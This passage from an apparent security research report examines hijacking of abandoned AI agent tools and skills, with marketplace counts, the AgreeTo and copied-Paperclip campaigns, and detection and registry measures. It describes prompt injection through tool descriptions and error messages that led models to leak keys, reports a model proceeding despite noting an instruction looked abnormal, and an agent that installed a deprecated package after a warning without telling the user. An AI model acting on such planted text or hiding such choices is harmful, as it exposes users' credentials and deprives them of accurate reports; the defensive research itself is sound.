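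The two groups total 516 listings, or about 1% of all listings. The number of distinct servers is probably lower, because Li and Gao added up listings across the four marketplaces and some links lead to the same repository. But they checked only GitHub account names, so they would have missed a server whose npm account or web domain was open to takeover.

They also found GitHub access tokens exposed on one of the marketplaces, mcp.so. The site displays setup examples that developers submit, and nine of 5,659 examples contained the developer's own token. Five of the tokens still worked in July 2025. Anyone who copied one of those five could have changed the developer's code without claiming any name, and a developer who had stopped working on the code would have been unlikely to notice.

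Li and Gao sent mcp.so their findings and a list of the servers that had leaked tokens, but received no reply. When they repeated the search, they found only one token, which had expired, so somebody had removed the others. They do not report what happened to the 516 listings.

Remote servers have a similar weakness in their web addresses. The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026), an article contributed by the security company OX Security, covers 15,465 servers in five registries, with 5,095 different hostnames between them. About 117 of these hostnames (2.3%) no longer worked, but only six were on expired domains that a stranger could register. Anyone who registered one would receive requests from every agent that still had the address in its settings. The article doesn't give the number of such agents.

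### Skills in seven repositories

Holzbauer and colleagues found the same problem in skills in early 2026. On the two marketplaces that send users to GitHub, 121 skills linked to seven repositories that a stranger could have recreated. Skills.sh listed 77 of the skills, from five repositories, and SkillsDirectory listed 44, from two. On average, taking over one repository would have affected about 17 skills.

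The researchers call the repositories abandoned, but the weakness they describe arises when an owner renames an account, so some owners may still have been working under another name. The researchers had to do part of the check by hand and limited it to repositories with at least five stars, so the true number of exposed skills is probably higher than 121.

Few people seem to have used these skills. The median download count for the exposed skills on Skills.sh was 25, and the highest was 2,032. SkillsDirectory gave no comparable figures, but one of its two exposed repositories had 159 stars, more than any of the five on Skills.sh.

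Holzbauer and colleagues registered the seven vacant account names and have kept them, so nobody else can use them. They told the marketplaces about the problem but do not report any reply.

| Count | Total examined | Open to a stranger | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Li and Gao, mid-2025 | 52,539 server listings on four marketplaces | 212 under deleted accounts, 304 under renamed ones | 0.4% and 0.6% |
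| Holzbauer and colleagues, early 2026 | 112,631 skill entries on two marketplaces | 121, in seven repositories | 0.1% |
| OX Security, October 2026 | 5,095 hostnames of listed servers | 6 | 0.1% |

### What researchers have shown in practice

An exposed name causes harm only if a stranger takes it and agents then fetch something from it. Neither research team carried out the whole sequence. Holzbauer and colleagues reserved the names but published nothing under them, and Li and Gao ran their attacks on servers they wrote themselves.

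The closest case to a full demonstration of a takeover involves a package name that never had an owner. Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, found that 237 GitHub repositories contained instructions for agents to install an npm package that did not exist. A language model had hallucinated the name, and people had copied it from one skill to the next. In January 2026 Eriksen published an empty package under that name. His article *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* reports that downloads followed and that some agents were trying to install it. Mirrors and scanners also download new packages, so not all the downloads can be attributed to agents. The people who copied the instruction had not checked whether the package existed, and they would have been no more likely to check whether a real package still had an active owner.

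Another case involved real harm but not clearly abandonment. *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the company Manifold Security found skill files containing placeholder web addresses, some of which were sending visitors to scams. The skills' authors may never have owned those addresses, so this does not show that anyone took over a skill.

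### The AgreeTo case

AgreeTo was a meeting scheduler that let people share their free hours by email. Its developer published it as a Chrome extension, which had about 1,000 users, and in December 2022 as an Outlook add-in in Microsoft's Office store. The Chrome version was last updated in May 2023. The product's web domain then lapsed, and by July 2024 users were asking in reviews whether it was defunct. Google removed the extension in February 2025, but Microsoft's store kept offering the add-in.

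The add-in's live address was at the hosting company Vercel. At some point the developer's project there disappeared, the address became available, and an attacker claimed it. Nobody has published the date of the takeover. Koi points out that the attacker did not have to submit anything to Microsoft, because the listing already existed.

Anyone who then opened AgreeTo inside Outlook saw a fake Microsoft sign-in page. The page sent the user's email address and password to the attacker, then redirected the user to the real Microsoft login, so the user would probably have assumed the first attempt had failed. Koi got into the channel where the attacker collected the data and found the details of over 4,000 victims, including card numbers and answers to bank security questions.

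Koi's figure may overstate the damage done through AgreeTo. The same attacker ran at least twelve phishing kits that imitated banks, internet providers and webmail services, and Koi calls the add-in one of the operation's channels. Microsoft's store doesn't show how many people installed an add-in, so there is no independent way to check the figure.

The attacker also left the most valuable access unused and only collected passwords. Koi warns that AgreeTo's standing permission to use email would have let the new owner read inboxes or send mail from victims' accounts. The attacker seems not to have had the original code, since the add-in's old icons and login functions no longer worked.

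Koi reported the add-in to Microsoft, which had removed it from the store by 12 February 2026. Idan Dardikman, Koi's chief technology officer, told The Hacker News that "the original developer did nothing wrong". The developer had built a real product and then stopped maintaining it, and the attacker exploited the delay before Microsoft noticed. The security company MDSec had warned in 2019 that attackers could misuse Office add-ins and that Microsoft's store could help spread them.

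### How far the precedent reaches

AgreeTo is the nearest precedent for remote tool servers because its users also depended on whoever controlled a live address. It was not an AI agent, however, and no language model was involved.

AgreeTo's victims had to open the add-in and type in a password, which gave a wary person a chance to stop. A tool server's answers go to the model first, and the user may see only a summary, so an attack through a tool server might need no mistake by the user.

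However, a stranger who claims only an address doesn't get anything stored on the old server, such as any calendar tokens that Ines's server kept for its users. The stranger would receive whatever the agents send from then on, including any key that a client attaches to its requests. AgreeTo's permission to use email was different, because Outlook granted it to whatever the add-in loaded. Someone who took over Ines's hosting account could get both the traffic and any stored tokens.

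### Attackers who made copies

Known attackers of agent users have mostly imitated legitimate tools. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) dates the first documented malware campaign through skills, which involved more than 30 of them, to February 2026. The same month, Koi's *ClawHavoc* raised its count of malicious skills on the ClawHub marketplace from 341 to 824. Island's *AgentBaiting* (2026) describes an operation with about 7,600 malicious GitHub repositories. More than 800 of them posed as skills or tool servers, and these appeared over 600 times in public registries and catalogs.

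The best-documented campaign took place on Skills.sh in July 2026. According to Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain*, an attacker set up a GitHub organisation on 2 July with a name closely resembling that of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and copied the real project into it. By 5 July Skills.sh was listing the copied skills, which were still harmless. The attacker added malicious instructions on 11 July, when six of the skills already showed 46,600 installs and ranked among the site's trending skills.

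The attacker put the instructions in a setup guide that the agent would open only if it needed to install Paperclip. The main file of each skill described an ordinary task, and several skills directed the agent to the skill that contained the guide. The guide presented the attacker's copy as the only supported way to install Paperclip and told agents not to use the real package. An agent that followed the guide ran a program that stole the user's credentials.

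The same attacker also published two malicious packages on PyPI. Researchers spotted one in under two hours and the other within an hour. The skills stayed up for three weeks, until Zenity Labs reported them. Vercel, which runs Skills.sh, and GitHub then removed them within twelve hours. By then the counters showed 1.7 million installs. The number of victims is unknown but far lower, because one user may install several of the skills several times. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* also reports that Zenity Labs found dozens of other malicious or dangerous skills.

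This campaign weakens the case that attackers will look for abandoned tools. Taking over a tool gives an attacker its existing users, but this attacker built an audience from nothing in nine days. That audience was much larger than that of the most popular skill Holzbauer and colleagues found open to hijacking, which had 2,032 downloads. Takeovers would become more attractive if a widely used server or skill lost its owner, or if marketplaces became better at rejecting copies.

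Some attackers also fake signs of maintenance. The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026) describes a campaign that the security company Apiiro reported in late November. The campaign's fake servers posed as tools for traders on two cryptocurrency exchanges. A bot had made 26,407 of the 26,511 commits in the repositories, and 1,222 of the 1,319 accounts that had starred, copied or posted on them looked mass-produced. A user trying to avoid neglected projects might have picked these because they looked active. The wallets that received redirected payments had taken in about $49,900.

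Other attackers have broken into tools that were still in service. The German web host Mittwald ran a tool server that let customers manage their hosting through an AI assistant. *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach* (David, 2026), drawing on the company's incident report, describes how an attacker found a flaw in the server, read the session tokens of customers who had used it, and compromised 56 customer projects. Mittwald was operating and monitoring the server at the time, so this was not a takeover of an abandoned tool.

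### How much the lack of a confirmed case means

So few tools were exposed that one would expect few takeovers or none. For npm, Zahan and colleagues had confirmed 2,818 maintainer accounts with lapsed email domains in 2021, and in the five years since, one probable npm attack by that route has come to light, the one on node-ipc. If attackers treated the 516 exposed server listings in the same way, the expected number of documented attacks over five years would be

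516 ÷ 2,818 ≈ 0.2.

An estimate based on a single case could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. But even at ten times the estimated rate, there would be only about two attacks in five years, and Li and Gao made their count less than a year and a half ago. The lack of a known case is therefore little evidence of whether attackers prefer or avoid abandoned agent tools.

A takeover may also have gone unrecognised. Someone who finds a malicious skill or server has to check its history to learn whether it always belonged to the attacker, and a remote server may have no available history.

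### What a new owner could do with the agent's permissions

*skills registry threat models* explains that every installed skill gets the permissions the user has approved for the agent's session, such as running commands, changing files and using the network. Some formats also let a skill list the tools it needs, which the host then treats as approved while the skill is active. A stranger who took over such a skill could add tools to the list in the next version. For a skill stored in a project's repository, the only check may be one prompt, shown when the user opens the project, that asks whether to trust the folder.

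Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research group, says that a malicious skill doesn't need a conventional software flaw because it can act through accounts the agent is already logged in to. It calls the result "complete control over the agent's identity". That holds only where the host doesn't isolate skills.

Some tool servers hold strong permissions. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) found servers that log in once at startup, for example to a company's Slack or Amazon cloud account, and use that login for every later call without checking who is calling. Because the credentials are valid, the outside service can't distinguish misuse from normal use. The paper considers strangers who can reach such a server, but someone who controlled its code could also use the login, without calling the server.

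Asking the user to approve each tool call gives limited protection. In the cryptocurrency campaign, the malicious program started as soon as the host launched the server, before the agent called any tool. A hijacked release of a local server could do the same.

### What a new owner could do with text

A remote server cannot run code on the user's machine, but it can send text to a model that has tools there. Li and Gao tested what an attacker could gain from this, using an adding tool like the one in their shadowing test. This time, the tool's description included instructions for the model to read the user's private login key first and pass it to the tool as a side note, supposedly because the tool would fail otherwise. A model that followed the instructions read the key with the host's own file-reading tool and sent it to the server with the two numbers. In another version, the tool returned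 an error message requesting the supposedly missing information.

They tried to make the model misuse three things: the host's built-in tools; the information sent with the request, such as the conversation and the list of tools; and tools from connected servers that act with the user's credentials. They used four hosts and three models, which gave ten combinations, and ran each test five times. Averaged over the ten combinations, the attack succeeded this often:

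| What the attack tried to misuse | Text in the tool's description | Text in an error message |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The host's built-in tools | 84% | 96% |
| Information sent with the request | 82% | 94% |
| Tools from connected servers | 60% | 74% |

Li and Gao ran these tests to show that the attacks were possible, and the models date from mid-2025, so the results don't estimate how often such attacks succeed today. GPT-4o often ignored the planted text, while Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro usually followed it. Gemini's displayed reasoning sometimes included a remark that the instruction looked abnormal, followed by a conclusion that it was better to go ahead.

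Planted text worked better in error messages than in tool descriptions. Error messages also suit someone who has taken over a remote server, because the tool's description can stay as the original owner wrote it and the planted text appears only when an agent calls the tool. Li and Gao found that the hosts did not display these messages to users. By default the hosts asked the user to confirm each call, but they also offered a mode that ran tools without asking.

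A forgotten server could also receive calls meant for another one. When two connected servers each had a tool called "send_email", Cursor, a code editor with an AI agent, always called the one listed first in the settings file, even when the model had chosen the other. An old server is likely to be near the top of that file, because people tend to add new ones at the end. If its new owner offered a tool with a common name, the user's messages could go to that owner. When Li and Gao reported the behaviour, Cursor acknowledged it and classed it as a functional issue.

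### Agents that install abandoned servers

Abandoned packages slowly lose users as developers replace them, but agents may keep bringing new users to abandoned tool servers. The security company Glow Labs reviewed coding sessions in which an agent had installed or suggested a deprecated server. *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (Zorz, 2026) reports that in 98% of these sessions the user had not named the deprecated server, and the agent appears to have taken the name from its training data. In one example, the user asked for a GitHub server, and the agent chose an archived one instead of the one GitHub maintains. npm has recorded more than 17.3 million downloads of the deprecated packages since July 2025.

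Glow Labs found four serious flaws in these servers. The worst is in one that lets an agent control a web browser. Instructions planted in something the agent reads can make it start any program on the user's machine, although the user approved only browsing. The maintainers replied that they had archived the server in May 2025 and would not fix it. Glow Labs had seen no attacks using the flaws.

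These servers have not changed hands, so they illustrate the harm from unrepaired code, not from takeover. They are relevant to takeover because a model can still produce a server's name after its owner leaves. Glow Labs looked only at sessions where an abandoned server had come up, so the 98% figure does not show how often agents choose one. Looking a package up before installing it may not help. In one session the agent checked npm, received a deprecation notice, installed the package anyway and did not tell the user.

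## How abandonment and changes of control are detected

Someone who relies on Ines's calendar tool needs to notice three separate events: she stops maintaining it, somebody else takes control of it, or its content becomes harmful. Any of these can happen without the others. A tool can go unmaintained for years without being attacked, and axios carried malicious code while its maintainers were actively working on it. A detector built for one of these events is therefore little help in detecting the other two.

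### Noticing that maintenance has stopped

A common automatic test comes from the Scorecard of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), a free program that grades repositories on 18 security checks. Tsakpinis, Ergüleç and colleagues (2026) set out the formula of its "Maintained" check in *Forecasting the Maintained Score from the OpenSSF Scorecard*. The check counts commits over the past 90 days, adds the issues and comments that the project's own members wrote, and compares the total with one action a week:

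score = 10 × (commits + issue activity) ÷ (90 ÷ 7), rounded, with a maximum of 10.

If Ines made four commits and answered two issues in that time, her repository scores 10 × 6 ÷ 12.9, or about 5. Repositories that are archived or less than 90 days old score zero.

A zero can therefore mean that a project is abandoned, finished or new. Tsakpinis and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 75.9% of PyPI packages scored zero. Many tool servers in the MCP registry are new enough to score zero because of their age alone. The check can also score a project too high, because it counts commits regardless of who makes them, and 13 commits on a single day are enough for a 10. The fake trading servers whose commits came almost entirely from a bot could have scored 10 once they were 90 days old.

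Tsakpinis and colleagues also forecast the score up to six months ahead for 3,220 repositories behind the most central PyPI packages. Their models predicted the right band (low, moderate or high) more than 95% of the time, which is easier to do if most repositories stay in the same band from one month to the next. They predicted the direction of change correctly about 79% of the time.

Panter and Eisty compared each project with its own past. Their scoring method, MALTA, relies most heavily on a measure of development activity:

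activity = min(1, recent commit rate ÷ earlier commit rate) × e^(−days since last commit ÷ 180).

MALTA compares the commit rate over the most recent 18 months with the rate over the 24 months before that. Suppose Ines went from two commits a month to one every two months, and made her last commit 180 days ago. Her recent rate is 0.25 of her earlier one, and the 180-day gap multiplies that by 0.37, so her activity is about 0.09 out of 1. MALTA gives 55% of the weight to this measure, 35% to how promptly maintainers deal with changes that outsiders propose, and 10% to popularity, open issues and whether the owner has archived the repository.

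Panter and Eisty tested the method on their Debian packages by using version numbers to sort the packages into active and declining ones, then measuring how often the score ranked a random active package above a random declining one. Random ranking would score 0.5. Commit activity alone reached 0.803, higher than the full score's 0.783. The responsiveness measure added mostly noise, at 0.550, and 44% of the projects had received no outside proposals to respond to.

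A stricter test used the 628 repositories that their owners had archived, with the archive flag removed from the score because it would have given away the answer. The result fell to 0.686. MALTA rated 90.9% of the archived repositories as high risk, but it also gave that rating to 55.3% of the others. Those percentages represent about 570 archived repositories and 5,760 others, so only one high-risk rating in eleven went to a project whose owner had formally closed it. The rest must include both projects abandoned without notice and finished projects, and the score cannot distinguish between them.

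MALTA also needs three and a half years of history, which no MCP server has. For a project with no earlier commits, the formula sets the ratio to 1, so the activity score depends only on the time since the last commit. A new server whose author stopped working on it two months ago would still score 0.72 for activity.

Companies that sell such detection use more kinds of evidence. Infield's *Identifying unmaintained open source packages at scale* describes a model that uses release history, commits, forks with newer commits than the original, and replies in which a maintainer says the project has ended. Language models find those replies. Infield trained the model on several hundred packages labelled by its staff. The article gives no error rates.

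Tools that detect abandoned software can themselves be abandoned. *Tracking Down Software Cluster Bombs* (2025) describes an attempt to use a browser extension from 2020 that identified unmaintained GitHub projects. The extension was no longer maintained, and the server it depended on was offline.

### Noticing that control has changed

A name that nobody holds is easier to spot than one that has changed owners. Before a user connects to a tool server, Li and Gao's program MCPInspect checks that the link in the server's listing works, that the GitHub account in the link still exists, and that the repository has files in it. If any check fails, the program warns the user. Otherwise it downloads the code for further checks.

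These checks work only while the name is vacant. Once a stranger has taken the name and uploaded a repository, the listing passes because the link works, the account exists and the files are there. The checks examine only the listing's current state and have no earlier record to compare it with. They can also raise false alarms, because a stranger who takes a vacant account can't always recreate what it held. Holzbauer and colleagues note that GitHub retires the names of some popular repositories. Li and Gao did not measure how often the account check is wrong. The four false positives they found when inspecting 41 servers by hand concerned flaws in the servers' code.

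Defenders can compare a package's releases using the registry's publishing records. npm can record that a release came from a "trusted publisher", an automated build process that the project registered in advance, or that it carries provenance, a signed statement of which process built it. Since November 2025, the npm-compatible installer pnpm has had an optional rule that refuses a release with weaker evidence than an earlier release of the same package. The rule is meant to catch an attacker who uses a stolen password to upload a release by hand, without that evidence.

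Santos-Grueiro replayed the rule on 12 reconstructed attacks with stolen credentials. It flagged the five in which the package had previously published such evidence. In the larger census of 1,654 attacked npm packages, only 17.5% had earlier evidence to compare a new release with. The attackers also had enough access to get 15 of the 17 flagged releases past the rule by adding their own evidence.

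The rule also blocked some legitimate releases. Of the 1,000 most downloaded npm packages, 16 failed to install at their latest version. Fourteen of those failures came from a single release, a security fix for an old version of semver, which is a package that compares version numbers. A maintainer had published the fix by hand, and pnpm reported it as a "possible package takeover" because a manual release and a takeover can leave identical records.

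Checking whether a new release has weaker evidence than earlier ones works better for active projects than for neglected ones. The last release of ctx before its takeover was in 2014 and that of phpass was in 2012, long before registries offered such evidence, so this check could not have flagged a stranger's release.

Another approach is to flag releases published by an unfamiliar account. This would have caught node-ipc, whose malicious releases came from an account that had never published that package. But it missed all 21 malicious npm releases whose publisher Santos-Grueiro could identify, because the attackers used accounts that had published the packages before. Comparing the accounts' email addresses as well would have flagged both malicious axios releases, but also raised 17 more alerts in 12 packages across the study's samples. The email comparison would probably miss the route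 most closely tied to abandonment, in which a stranger gets in through a lapsed email domain, because the stranger already controls the old address and has no need to change it.

These comparisons don't help when the owner hands the project over willingly. In XZ Utils, the attacker, known as Jia Tan, contributed for two years before releasing a backdoor, and *Wolves in the Repository* (2025) found malicious code in only eight commits. Researchers have therefore looked for signs in how such attackers gain influence. In *Beneath the Mask*, Nealon (2025) collected the public records of XZ Utils and 19 comparable projects, which included 1,996 people who had proposed changes. Forty of them had merged their own changes without anyone else's review. Nealon then excluded those who had contributed for two years before doing so, those whose first commit was more than four years old, and a few records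 with impossible or zero intervals.

Four people remained, and one was Jia Tan. The query would have matched on a merge from December 2022, fourteen months before the backdoored release. The other three were harmless:

- a new principal maintainer who had taken over after meeting the previous one in person;
- a contributor of long standing whose early work was under an email address not linked to their present account;
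- an employee of a large technology company whose email domain matched the project maintainer's.

Three false matches among nearly 2,000 people is a low rate, but Nealon chose the criteria from accounts of this attack and tested them on data that contained it. Nobody knows whether the criteria would find a different attacker. *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025) adds other signs from the same case, such as Jia Tan's growing centrality in the project and pressure on the maintainer from people with little other involvement.

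The signs would also mean less in a neglected project. If only one person is active, nobody else can review changes, so merging one's own is normal. Ines has presumably always done it, and a volunteer who took over her repository would do it too, whether honest or not. A meeting in person settled the matter for Nealon's first false match, but it left no trace in the commit history.

### Noticing that content has turned malicious

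Marketplaces run automatic scanners over the skills they list, so in principle they could catch a hijacked skill by its content, whoever controls the account. The scanners disagree to a remarkable extent. Holzbauer and colleagues compared five of them on 27,111 skills from Skills.sh. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 skills, but most of these had only one scanner against them:

| Scanners that flagged the skill | Skills |
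| --- | --- |
| One | 6,032 |
| Two | 1,629 |
| Three | 540 |
| Four | 168 |
| All five | 33 |

Some disagreement is reasonable, since one scanner may look for known malware and another for risky instructions. But a marketplace would remove nearly a third of these skills if it acted whenever any scanner flagged one, and about one in 800 if it acted only when every scanner did.

Disagreement between scanners doesn't show which ones are wrong. To find out, researchers need to test them on skills already known to be malicious or benign. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) used 80 malicious and 60 benign skills, while *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) and *SkillSentry* (2026) used larger collections. All three tested versions of Cisco's scanner, with very different results.

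| Test | Scanner | Malicious skills caught | Benign skills flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *The Devil Wears Markdown* | Cisco, judged by number of alerts | 91% | 55% |
| *The Devil Wears Markdown* | Cisco with a language model | 85% | 67% |
| *SkillSentry* | Cisco with a language model | 97% | 54% |
| *MaliciousSkillBench* | Cisco, local configuration | 7% | 0.4% |
| *MaliciousSkillBench* | SkillFortify | 55% | 42% |

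The scanner either catches most malicious skills and flags about half of the harmless ones, or leaves the harmless ones alone and misses nearly all the malicious ones. At the first setting, the share of alerts that are false depends on how rare malicious skills are. In a marketplace of 10,000 skills, 50 of them malicious, the error rates in the top row mean the scanner would catch about 46 malicious skills and flag about 5,470 harmless ones, so fewer than one alert in a hundred would point to a malicious skill. According to *One Detector Fits All* (2025), PyPI introduced malware scanning for its packages in 2020 and dropped it two years later because of the number of false positives.

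The collections of malicious skills used to test detection tools can give misleading results. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) gathered 703 malicious skills that real attackers had published and found that 81% came from two accounts, so scores on such a collection mostly reflect how well a tool recognises one campaign. The study therefore generated 3,214 more by adding malicious code or instructions to legitimate skills, and kept only those whose harmful behaviour could be observed in an isolated test machine. A tool's detection rate differed by up to 66 percentage points between the two collections. VirusTotal, a service that combines many antivirus engines, ranked near the bottom on the whole benchmark but at the top on the real-world skills alone.

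The generated skills are the closest thing in these tests to a takeover, because each is an honest skill with something harmful added. The best detector designed for skills caught 98.4% of those with harmful code, but did far worse when the harm was in the written instructions, where a stranger who inherited Ines's skill could choose to put it. All these tests also scan each skill by itself. A marketplace that kept old versions could give the scanner the changes since the last honest release, which should make detection easier, but none of the tests measured this.

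Scanners that only read a skill struggle to identify harmful ones because harmless skills also need powerful permissions. *SkillSentry* presents a tool that runs each skill in a decoy environment and classifies it by its behavior. In the paper's tests, the tool caught 96% of the harmful skills and rarely flagged a harmless one. As with the Outlook add-in, though, content that a skill fetches from the web can change after the test.

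Tool servers raise the same difficulty on a smaller scale. MCPInspect searches tool descriptions for phrases that tell a model to ignore earlier instructions and for labels meant to catch its attention. It found 18 suspicious descriptions across four marketplaces. Most were from demonstration servers, some of them made vulnerable on purpose for teaching, and five were from servers whose developers had only told the model to call another tool.

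### What the surrounding project adds

Holzbauer and colleagues thought many alerts arose because scanners examined skills in isolation. Ines's skill, for example, reads a login token and sends it to a web service, which looks like theft. The behaviour makes sense if the same repository contains a calendar program that uses the token to log in and a README explaining this.

To test the idea, they randomly selected 3,000 skills that both the Cisco scanner and their own analysis with a language model had rated as serious risks, and were able to download the repositories for 2,887. A language model then compared each skill with its repository, checking whether they covered the same subject, whether the code was similar, whether the README agreed, and whether the repository itself looked malicious. Only 15 skills (0.52%) remained suspicious. The run cost about $24, so a marketplace could afford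 to repeat it.

Holzbauer and colleagues counted a case as suspicious when the skill fitted its repository and the repository looked bad, so the 0.52% does not measure the share of flagged skills that are malicious. A hijacked skill in a repository with an honest history would fall outside that definition. Another 121 cases (4.2%) had a low combined score for fit and project maturity, and those might be a better place to look for hijacked skills. The model's input also included at most three code files from each repository, and no more than 100 lines of each. The analysis left out skills on ClawHub because they have no GitHub repository attached, although a large malware campaign took place on that marketplace.

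Two reviewers checked 20 of the flagged repositories by hand. Two of the repositories had disappeared, and both reviewers judged the other 18 benign. This supports the view that most alerts are false, but with only 18 repositories assessed, the true rate of malicious ones could still be as high as about 15%. The check also doesn't show whether the method recognises a malicious repository, since the sample contained none.

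### Correcting a scanner's count

The same problem affects scanners that look for careless code, and Kraishan measured how much. The census scanner searched the code of 14,353 tool servers for patterns associated with known weaknesses. It flagged 152 servers (1.06%) for command injection, in which text from a request can end up running as a command on the server's machine.

Kraishan then read 42 of the command injection findings and judged only seven to be real. The scanner's precision, meaning the share of its findings that are correct, was 7 ÷ 42, or about 0.17. Multiplying the two gives the corrected prevalence:

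1.06% × 0.17 ≈ 0.18%.

That is about 25 servers instead of 152. Because 42 findings is a small sample, the plausible range runs from 0.09% to 0.32%.

| Weakness | Servers flagged | Precision | Corrected share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accepts connections without proper checks | 9.57% | 0.71 | 6.83% |
| Does not fix the version of a dependency | 2.96% | 0.93 | 2.75% |
| Command injection | 1.06% | 0.17 | 0.18% |
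| Passes a caller's credentials to another service | 0.68% | 0.79 | 0.54% |

Command injection looked more common than passing on credentials before the correction, but is about a third as common after it. Precision is high where the pattern itself is the fault, as with a dependency that has no fixed version. It is low where the fault depends on what the program does later, such as whether a user's text ever reaches the command.

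One person did all the labelling and counted undecidable cases as false, so the precision figures may be somewhat low. The correction also removes false alarms without adding the problems the scanner missed. Kraishan inspected 120 files with no findings and found real problems in two, both involving passed-on credentials. Kraishan treats this 1.7% miss rate as small, but it is about three times the corrected share of servers with that weakness, 0.54%. Two cases give only a very rough estimate, but the true share could be well above 0.54%.

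### Signs of weak code and signs of takeover

Most users can't scan code and have to rely on what a listing shows. Kraishan used logistic regression to see which visible features are associated with a serious finding. This method estimates how each feature changes the odds of an outcome while the others stay fixed.

Servers with archived repositories had 1.52 times the odds of a serious finding, though the range of plausible values (1.05 to 2.21) only just excludes no effect. Overall, 11.1% of servers had a serious finding, so an archived repository would raise the figure for an otherwise typical server to about 16%. Neither a change within the past 180 days (1.22 times the odds, with a range of 0.89 to 1.68) nor having a licence made a reliable difference.

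Stars helped modestly in predicting scanner findings. The odds of a finding were about one-fifth as high for a server with 1,000 stars as for one of the same size and age with none. But popular servers tend to be larger, and larger servers have more findings, so stars alone had almost no correlation with weaknesses. All the features together explained little, with a pseudo-R² of 0.05, where 0 means no explanatory power. The analysis also used the scanner's raw findings, many of which were false.

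Even a much better model of this kind would not predict takeovers, because it describes the code, while a stranger gains control through an account, a name or an address. The weak point of ctx, for example, was its owner's email domain.

Some features could indicate lower risk in one respect and higher risk in another. Projects with more stars tend to have somewhat safer code, but they also give an attacker more users to reach. Archived projects tend to have slightly worse code, but an owner who archived a project may also have closed its accounts properly, unlike one who drifted away.

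A model of takeover risk would need information about the accounts that control a tool, and outsiders can see only part of it. It would also need to be trained on known takeovers. There are no confirmed takeovers of abandoned agent tools, so nobody can yet measure how accurate such a model would be.

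## Registry rules for accounts, names and unmaintained projects

A registry can make takeovers harder, even if it cannot recognise them, by requiring stronger logins, refusing to give vacant names to strangers, and telling users when an owner has left. npm, PyPI and GitHub have adopted such rules, some of them after attacks like the one on ctx, and agent registries have copied a few. There is little evidence that the rules work, because a registry can count the accounts a rule covers but not the attacks it prevented.

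### Logins and publishing credentials

The stranger who took over ctx needed only a password reset, because the owner's PyPI account had no second login factor. PyPI now requires one. According to its *Preventing Domain Resurrection Attacks* (2025), every account active since 1 January 2024 has a second factor, but an older account whose owner never came back may have none. A stranger who got into such an account could presumably register their own device as the second factor.

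Two-factor login can also cause a kind of abandonment. Nesbitt's *Dumb Ways for an Open Source Project to Die* describes projects whose developers still fix bugs but can't publish the fixes, because the login device for the only account with publishing rights is lost or the account's owner has left. The fixes stay in the repository, and users stay on the last published version. Giving a second person publishing rights would avoid this, but the second account can go dormant too, as the former contributor's did at Mastra.

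Many projects publish through an automated build process, which needs its own credential. The older method is to store a long-lived token that works until somebody revokes it. An abandoned project has nobody to do that, but the registry can. After attackers stole some publishing tokens, PyPI revoked all the affected ones and wrote to the maintainers, and the attackers do not appear to have used any of them on PyPI. With the newer method, the build service confirms the identity of the running process, and the registry issues a credential that soon expires, so there is no long-lived token to steal. This helps only if the registry also closes the older ways of publishing, since the Mastra attacker published by hand.

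Publishers can use the newer method with the official MCP registry by publishing from GitHub's build service, which requires no stored secret. The alternatives involve storing a GitHub token or a private key. Model Context Protocol's guide advises organisations to keep such a token in a protected publishing environment, not among the repository's ordinary secrets. However, the guide's example setup still uses a stored npm token to publish the package, so a project that copied it would protect its registry listing better than the package itself.

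The login rules of npm and PyPI protect many tool servers, but not all, without any action by agent registries. In the August 2026 census by Kraishan, 73.1% of the registry's 72,606 version records declared a package and 35.9% declared a remote address. About 27% declared no package, and the security of those servers depends on the publisher's hosting account and domain. These figures count versions, so servers with frequent releases weigh more heavily.

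### Email domains that lapse

Since 2025, PyPI has checked for expired email domains before anyone else can buy them, to block the method used on ctx. The owner of an expired domain can usually renew it at the normal price for up to 45 days, then recover it for a higher fee during a 30-day redemption period. Five days after that period ends, the domain becomes available to anyone.

PyPI checks domains every 30 days, which should catch most lapsed ones while their former owners can still recover them. Once a domain enters redemption, PyPI stops treating email addresses there as verified and no longer sends password resets to them. By 18 August 2025 it had unverified more than 1,800 addresses, about 1,500 in the first batch and roughly 300 over the following ten weeks. Domains keep lapsing, so a single clean-up would soon be out of date.

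The rule would probably have stopped the ctx attacker. It has three weaknesses, two of which PyPI acknowledges:

- PyPI doesn't detect a domain that changes hands without expiring, because it assumes that both parties agreed to the transfer.
- When somebody asks to recover an account, PyPI may request proof through other services. If the owner used the same lapsed address there, a stranger could supply that proof.
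- A domain that a stranger bought before the checks began in April 2025 looks like any other active domain.

PyPI advises owners to add a second email address with a different provider, but owners who have left are unlikely to do so. Not all of the 1,800 addresses PyPI cut off would have let an attacker into an account, because some of the accounts had a second factor.

Agent registries could easily copy this rule because the status of a domain is public. The rule would be more useful there because a domain can be the publisher's identity or the address that agents contact, and a stranger who acquires that address doesn't need to reset anything. Registries would have few results to follow up if expired domains are as rare among server addresses as OX Security found.

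### Vacant names and where marketplaces keep files

When the owner of a popular GitHub repository renames or deletes their account, GitHub may retire the repository's name so that someone who later takes the account name can't recreate the repository. This protection applies only above a certain number of downloads, and it didn't cover the seven repositories that Holzbauer and colleagues found strangers could take over. Most agent tools have few users, so the rule is a poor fit for them.

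Whether a marketplace needs GitHub's rule depends on where it keeps its files. Nesbitt estimates that about 1.7% of npm packages point to a repository that no longer exists. These packages still install, because npm holds the files. Skill marketplaces differ on this point:

| Marketplace | How a skill gets listed | Where the installer gets the files |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ClawHub | The publisher logs in with a GitHub account and uploads it | ClawHub's own copy |
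| SkillsDirectory | The publisher logs in with a GitHub account and submits it for moderation | GitHub, though the website also offers a download |
| Skills.sh | Automatically, when somebody installs it with the marketplace's tool and usage reporting is on | GitHub |

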